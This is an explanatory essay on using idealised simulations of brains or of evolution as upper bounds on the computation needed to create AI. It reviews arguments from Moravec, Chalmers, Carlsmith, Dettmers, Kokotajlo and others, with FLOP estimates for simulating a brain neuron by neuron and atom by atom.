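# Idealised simulations as upper bounds on the difficulty of creating AI

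## Brains and evolution as proof that intelligence can be built

In the debate over how hard it is to create artificial intelligence, an idealised simulation is an imagined computer program that reproduces either a human brain or the evolutionary history that led to brains. Evolution produced human brains without a designer. If brains and evolution are both physical processes that a computer can imitate, then a large enough computer imitating either of them would produce a system that performs as well as a person. Creating AI can therefore be no harder than carrying out such a simulation, and somebody may well find an easier method. This upper bound holds even if nobody ever runs the program.

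This reasoning goes back at least to the 1970s, and since 2020 forecasters have used it directly to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Whether they should depends on how much of a brain, or of evolution, the imagined program has to simulate, and on how anyone could find that out.

### Measuring difficulty in computation

Most writers measure difficulty in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measure speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put one V100 graphics chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s, so it can perform roughly 10^19 FLOP in a day. The Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, is between three and four orders of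 magnitude (factors of ten) faster. Computers also need memory and fast connections, which FLOP don't measure, and Carlsmith's figures assume an adequate supply of both.

Creating a mind takes much more computation than running one. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. At full efficiency, the same V100 could label ten thousand pictures a second but would need more than a day to train the classifier. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) argued that a big computer at the factory could do a robot's learning once, so that every copy of the software would be "born" educated.

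The computation needed to run a brain is easy to confuse with the computation needed to find one through evolution. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Epoch AI, summarising a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, puts the evolutionary search at about 10^41 FLOP, the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take over two hundred million times the age of the universe to do that much computation.

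An upper bound is a figure that the minimum resources needed to create AI cannot exceed if the stated premises hold, and a lower bound is a figure that they cannot fall below. If a train goes to Edinburgh for £60, the cheapest way of getting there costs at most £60, which is an upper bound. To establish a lower bound of £20, one would have to rule out every cheaper way, including hitchhiking. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that nothing less will do. Brains and evolution are each a single example of something that worked, so they can support only upper bounds.

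The literature uses "upper bound" and "lower bound" more loosely than this. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) called 10^17 operations per second the upper bound for simulating a brain neuron by neuron, and 10^14 the lower bound. The lower number came from Moravec's comparison of the retina with robot vision programs. That comparison doesn't rule out a program that needs fewer operations, so 10^14 is a low estimate, not a strict lower bound.

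The forecasts concern transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Carlsmith and Cotra wrote their reports. Its staff found that readers kept taking the term to mean something milder, so they specified a larger change in human welfare and power than the Black Death or the two world wars brought. Speaking on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described it as a program, or a set of programs, with that much impact. Because the definition concerns effects, AI could be transformative without being human-level, or the reverse. For example, a human-level system that was very expensive to run might change very little. To apply a bound on human-level AI to transformative AI, a forecaster also has to assume that people could afford to run many copies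 of the system.

### Two templates

An idealised simulation can either copy a working brain or rerun the evolutionary process that produced brains. To copy a brain, researchers would measure its structure in enough detail to write a program that reproduces its function. Most of the computation would go into running the copy, which is measured in FLOP/s, and the FLOP count would leave out the work of scanning and modelling. To rerun evolution, researchers would start with a population of simple simulated creatures, vary them, test them and keep the better ones until something of human ability appeared. The computation for this approach is measured as the total FLOP used in the search.

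Neither copying a brain nor rerunning evolution requires anyone to understand intelligence. Both therefore address the standard objection to forecasts based on computer speed, which is that a fast machine does nothing without the right program. A copied brain already has its program in its wiring, and a rerun of evolution finds one by trial and error.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, started from animals. Octopuses and squid share with vertebrates only a very early ancestor, something like a hydra with a primitive nerve net, and yet they have large brains and good eyes and learn quickly. Crows and ravens parted from the human line about 300 million years ago, and they rely on forebrain regions that mammals lack for the kinds of learning that mammals do with the cerebral cortex. Moravec took these as separate inventions of intelligence.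 His argument from them has roughly the following steps:

1. Intelligence arose several times in separate lineages, so it need not be as difficult to construct as people assume.
2. Evolution got there by trying possibilities and keeping the best, with limited time and with whatever parts the earlier stages had left.
3. Human culture searches in essentially the same way but orders of magnitude faster, because people exchange ideas and can predict simple outcomes before trying them.
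4. So people should be able to build intelligence too, and "in short order".

Moravec compared building intelligence to building aircraft. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He extended the analogy to computing power. An underpowered aircraft is extremely hard to design, but with enough thrust even a shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were too weak by a factor of about a million. To get this figure, he treated the brain as 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch once a millisecond, and compared the result with a PDP-10, a typical laboratory machine. He expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy the missing computing power.

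*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), notes filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied sharply to the essay in the same month. The writer shared the general optimism but doubted the conclusions, arguing that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas of the time, while existing machines might already be fast enough if programmed well. The writer added that engineers can build things that could never have evolved.

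Most of these objections don't undermine an upper bound. If the machines of 1976 were fast enough, or if engineers can find better designs than evolution could, then AI needs less computation than the bound allows. The worry about missing ideas is more serious. It is a strong objection to Moravec's ten-year forecast, which relied on people inventing the software once they had the hardware. It is much weaker against literally copying a brain or rerunning evolution, where computation substitutes for the ideas, though this would take far more computation than Moravec had in mind.

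The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument its standard form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that keeps people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. The conditional premise is supported by the fact that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so beings who have both should in principle be able to do the same job much faster. Chalmers lists possible objections, such as that evolution may have had supernatural help, needed a history too complicated to duplicate, or been enormously lucky. He adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously"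 to both premises to make such objections explicit, which makes the conditional easier to accept and moves the dispute to whether evolution did work that way. The luck objection is the hardest to answer, because any species able to raise the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

The step from "evolution did it" to "people can do it" also combines two arguments, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* The first is that evolution's success shows the problem to be fairly easy, so clever engineers will solve it somehow. This requires a separate reason for confidence in engineers, which cannot come from the fossil record. The second is that computers will become fast enough to run evolutionary algorithms with as much selective power as natural selection had. Only the second argument gives a way to estimate the computation required,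 and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of steadily improving hardware.

### The argument from brain emulation

Chalmers gives a parallel argument based on copying the brain. He defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's inner workings close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
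2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Biology supports the claim that the brain is a machine, because every organ, including the brain, appears to consist of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Chalmers appeals to physics to argue that we can emulate this machine. A computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine. The remaining premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation reproduces human behaviour and Chalmers counts a system that does so as AI.

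A safe upper bound on the difficulty of creating AI is conceivable because someone who simulates every molecule in a brain does not need to know which ones matter to thought.

J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people can outdo any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he adds that even if ordinary computers could not emulate human thought, AI would not have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose holds, then engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too.

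That reply preserves Chalmers's conclusion but not a bound in FLOP. A brain that ran on non-algorithmic physics would still prove that matter can be intelligent, but no number of arithmetic operations would be an upper bound on the difficulty of creating AI. Establishing such a bound therefore takes a stronger premise than showing that AI is possible.

### What both arguments assume

The arguments from copying a brain and from rerunning evolution both rest on the assumptions that brains work by physical processes and that a computer can reproduce the processes that matter to performance. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. A non-physical mind that acted on neurons might be impossible to emulate. Bostrom assumes that quantum phenomena play no functional role in high-level thought. Carlsmith grants at the outset that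 a powerful enough computer can perform any cognitive task a brain can.

The assumption about computers does not require the brain to be a computer or to do anything resembling a FLOP. Meteorologists simulate storms with arithmetic even though storms don't do arithmetic.

Performance here means what a system can do. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could match human behaviour and still lack understanding or a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside here by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious is then a separate question, which could affect the difficulty of creating AI only if consciousness changed behaviour in a way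 that a computer cannot reproduce. That possibility brings back the objection about non-physical minds.

### The safe simulation and the cheap one

Nobody yet knows which of the brain's processes matter to performance. Bostrom acknowledged this in 1998 but thought simple standardised units could probably replace real neurons. Among the experts Carlsmith consulted, some start from simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add detail, while others start from the full biophysical complexity and want evidence that a simplification loses nothing important.

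A simulation that includes everything avoids the dispute but requires an absurd amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom note that complete microphysical accuracy would push the requirement to "utterly infeasible proportions" even for the simulated creatures' surroundings, without their brains. An upper bound that high shows that creating AI takes a finite amount of computation, but it doesn't help determine whether the machines of the next decade could do it.

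The simplest neuron models need about 1,000 FLOP/s each, so a hundred billion of them need 10^14 FLOP/s, the capacity of one V100 GPU. Forecasters can use that figure, but it measures the compute needed to run a network of simplified neurons, and no such network has ever matured as a person does, learned a language or done expert work. The existence of human brains shows that a simulation copying them in full would work, but nobody has the compute to run one. The claim that the simplified network would perform as well as a brain is a hypothesis about neuroscience that could be false.

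## What makes an estimate an upper bound

A brain simulation can fail to give an upper bound in two ways: the simulated brain might not work, or running it might cost more than the published figure. A little notation keeps these apart. Let m be a method of creating AI and C(m) its true cost. Let D, for difficulty, be the least cost over all the methods that work. Since D is a minimum, every working method m satisfies

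D ≤ C(m).

Nobody knows C(m) exactly for a brain, so researchers publish an estimate, B. To use B as an upper bound on D, they have to show two things:

1. The method m would work.
2. B is at least as large as C(m).

If both hold, then D ≤ C(m) ≤ B. If either fails, B might still exceed D, because a method unrelated to brains might need less compute, but the simulation would give no reason to believe that B exceeds D. All three quantities have to be in the same unit, either FLOP/s or total FLOP.

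Carlsmith gives an analogy in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study. Someone wants to build a bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so they count its bricks. If there are 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough. The minimum may be lower, but they can't tell how much lower from one bridge, because they don't know how efficient a bridge can be. If the existing bridge is steel, they have to work out how many bricks would do the same job, which is closer to comparing neurons with computer chips. Carlsmith thinks it makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, and he has a similar complaint about the computing power "equivalent" to a brain. He asks instead how much computing power would be enough.

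### Which simplifications are safe

Suppose a researcher estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. Rounding 86 billion neurons up to 100 billion raises B without changing the simulation, so it can't break either condition. This is a conservative assumption, one that errs in the direction that keeps the conclusion safe.

Suppose instead that the simulated neurons learn, but the researcher forgets to include the operations that change their connections in the estimate. The simulation might work, but it needs more computation than B, which breaks the second condition. The same problem arises if someone estimates the computation for a rerun of evolution from the creatures' nervous systems alone and leaves out their surroundings.

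Leaving a mechanism out of the simulation itself has a different effect. If the researcher decides that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, don't matter to thought and deletes them from the program, the lower estimate of the computation needed is correct, because the program has less to compute. But the changed program might not work, because glia may matter after all.

Once researchers notice a missing cost, they can usually add it to the total easily. But they need evidence about how brains work, or a simulation they can run, to find out whether a missing mechanism matters.

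### How confident a bound can be

Researchers are rarely certain of either condition. Whenever m works and costs no more than B, D is at most B, so

P(D ≤ B) ≥ P(m works and C(m) ≤ B).

The right-hand side is the chance that m works, multiplied by the chance that it requires no more than B if it works. The left-hand side can be larger because an unrelated method might also require less than B.

The figures in this example are invented. Three teams design simulations of the same brain. One tracks molecules and needs 10^44 FLOP/s, another divides each cell into compartments and needs 10^22, and the third treats each neuron as a single point and needs 10^15. These compute requirements are certain, but a neuroscientist is only 99% confident that the molecular simulation would perform as well as the brain, 85% confident that the compartment simulation would, and 50% confident that the point-neuron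 simulation would. D is therefore at most 10^44 with a probability of at least 99%, at most 10^22 with at least 85%, and at most 10^15 with at least 50%. Moving from molecules to compartments lowers the figure by 22 orders of magnitude and confidence by 14 percentage points. Moving from compartments to point neurons lowers the figure by only seven more orders of magnitude and confidence by another 35 percentage points. At 50% confidence, 10^15 is a plausible estimate, but calling it an upper bound would be misleading.

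The chance that D exceeds 10^15 may be lower than 50%, because if the point neurons fail, engineers might still find a program unlike a brain that runs on the same machine. If the neuroscientist gives that a 40% chance, the probability that D is at most 10^15 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%.

If the team with the compartments is only 90% sure that its simulation needs no more than 10^22 FLOP/s, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77%. The team could publish 10^23 instead and be 99% sure that this is enough, which raises the probability to about 84%. But however high the team sets the figure, this simulation can't guarantee more than 85%, because the program may lack something essential. Extra FLOP/s reduce that doubt only if they would be enough to run a more detailed program. Carlsmith leaves room for a more detailed program by allowing up to 100 FLOP for each electrical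 pulse that reaches a synapse, where simple models need about one.

### Approximations and idealisations

Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) distinguishes two practices that scientists often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one being studied.

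One of Norton's examples is an object of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium such as air. Its speed after time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. When k is small, the speed early in the fall is very nearly gt. A physicist who writes gt for the speed of the real object is approximating. A physicist who imagines another object falling in a vacuum, where gt is exactly right, is idealising.

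One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the formula and dropping the imaginary object, but the reverse can fail. For example, biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria with an exponential curve, which is slightly wrong because the number of bacteria is always whole. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but imagining an infinite colony would not make the curve exact, because the equation would reduce to "infinity equals infinity" and no longer describe growth.

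Whether an idealisation succeeds also depends on the property of interest. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but may fail if we want to know how it floats.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is an approximation of the number in a real human brain. If it is 10% too low, a cost based on it is about 10% too low as well. A brain made of point neurons is an idealisation. Its neurons have no shape or chemistry, and each one fires when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. No animal has a brain like that. The first condition for an upper bound is a claim about what this imaginary brain could do, and describing a real brain with only small errors isn't enough to establish it. The imaginary brain's neurons might fire at realistic rates, but it might still never learn a language.

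A simulation doesn't have to resemble the brain to provide an upper bound. If a network of point neurons learned to do everything a person can do, it would be a good method of creating AI, even if it worked in a way no brain does and so was a poor model of the brain. It does have to match human performance, which most brain simulations leave untested. In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers complained that brain simulations "have no memories" and that the people who run them check whether the electrical activity looks realistic without asking whether it means anything.

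### Reading the bound backwards

Dettmers wrote that post to argue that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. He thought earlier forecasters had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. Experiments had shown that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, produce electrical spikes of their own, and Dettmers concluded that a single neuron works much like a small convolutional network, the type of program then used to recognise images. He therefore estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, which he called a lower bound because it left out glia, electrical synapses, gene regulation and much else. The fastest supercomputer of the time would have needed about 21 doublings in speed to reach that figure. Dettmers calculated that this would take until between 2037 and 2078, and he thought an estimate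 beyond 2100 "might not be too far off" once everything he had left out was included.

His conclusion requires a lower bound on D, but his figure is a lower bound on C(brain), the computation needed to simulate a brain. Even if C(brain) is at least 10^21, the existence of brains shows only that D ≤ C(brain), so D could be 10^21, 10^15 or 10^9. Finding more machinery inside neurons raises the computation needed to copy a brain in full, but not the computation needed for the most efficient method of creating AI.

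The arithmetic behind the figure also overcounts, which is harmless in an upper bound but undermines a lower bound. Dettmers multiplied 86 billion neurons by 200 rounds of activity per second, by 10,000 synapses over five time steps, and by 250 dendritic branches over another five. Multiplying synapses by branches counts a calculation for every pairing of the two, although most synapses aren't on the branch they're paired with. A program could add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches, which would take roughly 10,000 + 250 steps where Dettmers counted 10,000 × 250. That change alone lowers the figure by a factor of more than two hundred.

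Dettmers recognised that he had to rule out more efficient methods. He called it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns. He also argued that evolution has probably optimised the brain exhaustively, because the brain uses so much energy. He wrote that animals have almost exactly as many neurons as their diets can support, and that humans could support theirs only after they learned to cook. If the brain were already the most efficient possible design, C(brain) and D would be about the same, and a lower bound on one would also serve as a lower bound on the other.

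This is the part of his case that bears on D, and it is weak. Evolution favoured brains that use few calories, and it had to build them from cells. As Carlsmith notes, brains also have to fit in a limited volume, grow from a limited genome and run on slow, unreliable parts, and evolution couldn't redesign them from scratch. An organ can be close to optimal under those constraints and still be a wasteful design for a silicon chip. Dettmers's other reply was that the hope of better algorithms is unfalsifiable, since only finding them would prove it. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the hope as established. But a proof that no algorithm needing little compute exists would refute the hope, and a forecast that rules out human-level AI for a century depends on something close to such a proof. The proof would have to exclude every method, including those nobody has thought of, which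 fits Carlsmith's remark that sufficiency is easier to show than necessity.

In December 2025, Dettmers returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing from the physical reality of computation and shifting his emphasis from the brain to computers. A ceiling on what computers can deliver would make any upper bound above it useless for forecasting. But the ceiling would show that AI is impossible only if it were below a lower bound on what AI needs.

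### Birds and planes

In 2015, Dettmers addressed the objection that planes fly well without birds' intricate machinery. He agreed that it was partly right, but asked where to draw the line between the details that matter and those that don't. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo took the comparison much further than Moravec had, arguing that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build.

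He argues that human brains would be complicated even if a simple design were enough for AI, so their complexity isn't evidence about whether a simple design is enough. In his example, a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. An animal with a brain that large would need far more food and would be harder to give birth to, so evolution would favour clever modules that got the same results from less tissue. An animal that needed ten times as much experience would be more likely to die before it finished learning, so evolution would also favour instincts. And much of the brain's structure may exist to make people want things that help them reproduce, which an engineer has no reason to copy.

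Kokotajlo supported this with the history of flight. He and a research assistant collected the power-to-weight ratios of engines and found that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle. People still didn't understand then how birds soared for long distances, and planes used far more energy than birds do. Kokotajlo thinks that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments explain why they were the ones who invented it.

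Kokotajlo thinks an argument that AI lacks some property of the brain could be sound, but it would have to show that transformative AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after they can build large enough networks and train them for long enough. His example is learning from little data. Perhaps an AI that ran a company or designed chips would have to learn about as quickly as people do, since otherwise its skills would be out of date before it acquired them, and perhaps larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. He thinks this is a good argument but didn't accept it, partly because he suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes needed the energy efficiency of birds.

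Flight is a single case, and people chose it for the comparison because they knew how it turned out. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence that brain-sized networks will be enough, and he wanted a wider study of inventions with biological counterparts. His main argument, which doesn't depend on the flight case, removes one reason for thinking that D is high but doesn't show that D is low.

### Lower bounds idealise in the other direction

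A lower bound requires making the problem easier than it really is. If an imaginary engineer with every advantage can't create AI for less than some cost L, then real engineers, who have fewer advantages, can't either. Every idealisation in a lower bound must therefore favour the builder, whereas the safe assumptions in an upper bound all raise the estimated cost.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to construct a lower bound in this way. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to train a program to behave like a person. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, free of noise and bias. She may use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She knows that a suitable program exists. Her program doesn't even have to be good, because the bar is

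Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in that situation. If a person might show 2 of 100 possible behaviours, random guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and the program must beat that rate by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as n, the length of the description of a situation, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

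Van Rooij and colleagues then prove that her task is intractable, which means that no method can complete it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. They link it to a puzzle that computer scientists already considered intractable. The solver receives labelled examples and a promise that either some small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and must decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would reveal the first case, and repeated failure would point to the second. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so she can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a human-like system is "astronomically unlikely" to appear within the next few decades.

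Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof is about a different task. To solve the puzzle, the learning method has to handle any examples the puzzle contains, and these could follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Dr. Ingenia only has to learn human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people who play chess mostly make legal moves. The theorem shows that every fast method fails on some source of data, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a source.

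Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The steps of the proof stay the same, and it seems to show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, yet programs have done so since 2012. One could also "prove" in the same way that a program can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one in several respects but harder in one, by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data. Their result is therefore not a lower bound on the real task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that the real task is tractable. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and deal with learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that behaviour. Someone might defend the proof by pointing out that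 people can carry out some algorithms whose outputs are very hard to learn from examples, but Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that learning might become much easier if the training data included the intermediate steps. Even a repaired theorem would only describe how the required computation grows with n. Estimating the FLOP needed for situations as complex as the ones people handle would require a further argument.

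Any lower bound must also be consistent with the existence of human intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Earth, a physical system, produced organisms with language. If no physical process could do that tractably, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here, or P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. This argument is a serious problem for the broader claim by van Rooij and colleagues that creating human-level cognition is inherently intractable. It is less of a problem for a theorem about learning from recorded behaviour, since evolution had no recordings of human behaviour to learn from.

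### Other things AI might need

Even a sound upper bound on the computation needed to create AI does not limit the other requirements. D is the least computation that any working method needs, but that method may also require things that more computation cannot provide.

Creating AI may also take data that is hard to get. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games of Go, which it could generate by playing against itself, but a program can't generate a record of how real patients respond to a new drug this way. Copying a brain takes measurements, and Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. Knowledge can be just as scarce, and the method that needs the least computation may well take the most insight to find.

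Calendar time is a separate question, because more computing capacity does not necessarily shorten it. If engineers copied a newborn's brain and ran it at its natural speed, it would take about twenty years to reach adulthood. A machine with a thousand times the capacity could run a thousand such brains in parallel, but none would mature sooner unless the machine could also run each one faster.

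## Bounds from the physics of the brain

If a program simulates every atom in a brain, the bound depends on whether a computer can simulate physics and on how much computation that takes.

### Can a computer simulate physics?

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on what it would take to copy a brain, starts from a similar idea, the physical Church-Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer, can compute anything a physical process can compute. Nobody has proved it. The case for it is that computers can solve the known equations of physics to high accuracy, and nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine can't.

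Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the brain is too noisy for the digits lost in rounding to matter. They are replying to people who doubt the thesis because voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, while a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. A number stored in M bits can represent a signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels. With 16 bits, this is 96 decibels, which corresponds to errors of about one part in 65,000. In recordings of the brain's electric fields, the signal fluctuates by a few millivolts and the background noise is tens of microvolts, or roughly one part in a hundred of the signal.

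A brain may also contain only a finite amount of information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that quantum theories of gravity limit a bounded region to about 10^69 qubits, or quantum bits, per square metre of its surface. A sphere big enough to hold a 1.5-litre brain has a surface of about 0.06 square metres, so a brain could hold at most about 6 × 10^67 qubits. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that nobody yet knows how to reproduce all our observations of the universe on a computer. This is a smaller problem for simulating a brain, which depends on electrons, atomic nuclei and the electric forces between them, because physicists have had good equations for those since the 1920s.

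Solving these equations exactly for a brain, which has about 10^26 atoms, takes far too much computation. To describe classical particles, a program stores a position and a velocity for each, so twice as many particles take twice the memory. Quantum particles can be in a combination of many joint states, and the program has to store a number for each one. If each of n particles has two possible states, that makes 2^n numbers. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and three hundred need about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

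Richard Feynman drew attention to this exponential growth in 1982 and suggested simulating quantum systems on quantum computers. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that such a computer could simulate particles with local interactions in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the system. That would give a reasonable bound in quantum operations, but all known general methods of converting those operations into FLOP bring back the exponential growth.

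Sandberg and Bostrom give no estimate of the computing resources a quantum-level simulation of the brain would need. They consider the proposal, associated with Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, that the brain computes with quantum states in microtubules, the tiny tubes that stiffen its cells. If each of 10^16 microtubules held one qubit and they all worked together, an ordinary computer would need about 2^(10^16) bits to emulate them. Sandberg and Bostrom think this proposal is very unlikely. By one calculation, such states would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect neural activity. Supporters answer that something in the cell might protect these states.

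### Simulating every atom

Chemists usually avoid the exponential growth by treating atoms as small balls that obey Newton's laws. This method, called molecular dynamics, uses a formula called a force field to calculate the forces between atoms. Bonded atoms act as if joined by springs, electric charges attract or repel, and atoms that come too close push each other away. The program calculates the force on every atom, updates its velocity and position, and repeats this for each tiny time step.

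The steps have to be about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) long, because the lightest atoms vibrate on their bonds about once every ten femtoseconds. One second of brain activity therefore takes 10^15 steps. The number of atoms follows from the brain's weight, since 1.5 kilograms of water contains about 1.5 × 10^26 atoms. If each atom needs roughly 1,000 FLOP per step, the total is

10^26 atoms × 10^15 steps per second × 10^3 FLOP = 10^44 FLOP/s.

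The Fugaku supercomputer would take about 600 million times the age of the universe to simulate one second of a brain. Simulating a newborn's brain for twenty years would take about 6 × 10^52 FLOP, over a hundred billion times Cotra's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. That estimate counts only the computation that neurons perform, not the motion of their atoms.

The figure of 1,000 FLOP per atom is probably too low. Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so each atom has about 400 others within a nanometre of it, and a force field needs a few dozen operations for each pair. Calculating each pair only once would still take several thousand FLOP per atom, and the weaker forces from further away would add more, so a cautious overall estimate would be 10^45.

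Sandberg and Bostrom give costs for several kinds of molecular simulation. They assume 1,000 FLOP per item per step wherever they give a total.

| What the program tracks | Items | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and metabolite levels in each cell compartment | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes inside cells | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
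| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| Quantum interactions | about 10^26 atoms | 10^13 to 10^20 | unknown |

The estimate for single molecules is 10^43 rather than 10^44 because there are about ten times fewer molecules than atoms. It is thirteen orders of magnitude above the estimate for protein locations. Four of those orders come from the larger number of items and nine from the shorter time step, which is needed because a program that follows individual molecules has to track their vibrations, while one that follows concentrations can skip them.

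Simulations described as "molecular" can require very different amounts of computation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, a figure Carlsmith cites in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for tracking protein complexes, and more than thirteen orders of magnitude below their estimate for tracking every molecule.

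### What the atomic simulation leaves out

A brain made of balls and springs is still an idealisation. In an ordinary force field, the springs never break, so no chemical reactions take place. Real neurons depend on reactions to make neurotransmitters, release energy and strengthen synapses. Chemists can add reactions with more elaborate force fields or by treating small regions with quantum mechanics, but both methods require more than 1,000 FLOP per atom. They would also have to be sure that the simulation included every important reaction.

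Nobody could supply the starting positions and velocities of 10^26 atoms either. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, experts agreed that scanning a brain in blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, each containing over 100,000 atoms, would be enough for the coarser simulations they favoured. For a quantum-level simulation, Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that physical limits on measurement would be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

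But to create AI, researchers need only simulate a healthy human brain, not copy a particular person's. They might scan the outlines of the cells, fill them with standard molecules in realistic proportions and let the simulation settle. They might not need to capture the brain's electrical activity at the moment of the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, although their brain activity had temporarily stopped. A simulation started without the original activity would lose whatever the brain was thinking about when scanned but could keep its skills. Nobody has tried this at close to the scale of a brain, so it remains an assumption that the simulation would work.

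The brain would also need a body and something to perceive, since people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that. Both are negligible compared with 10^44.

### Chaos and typical behaviour

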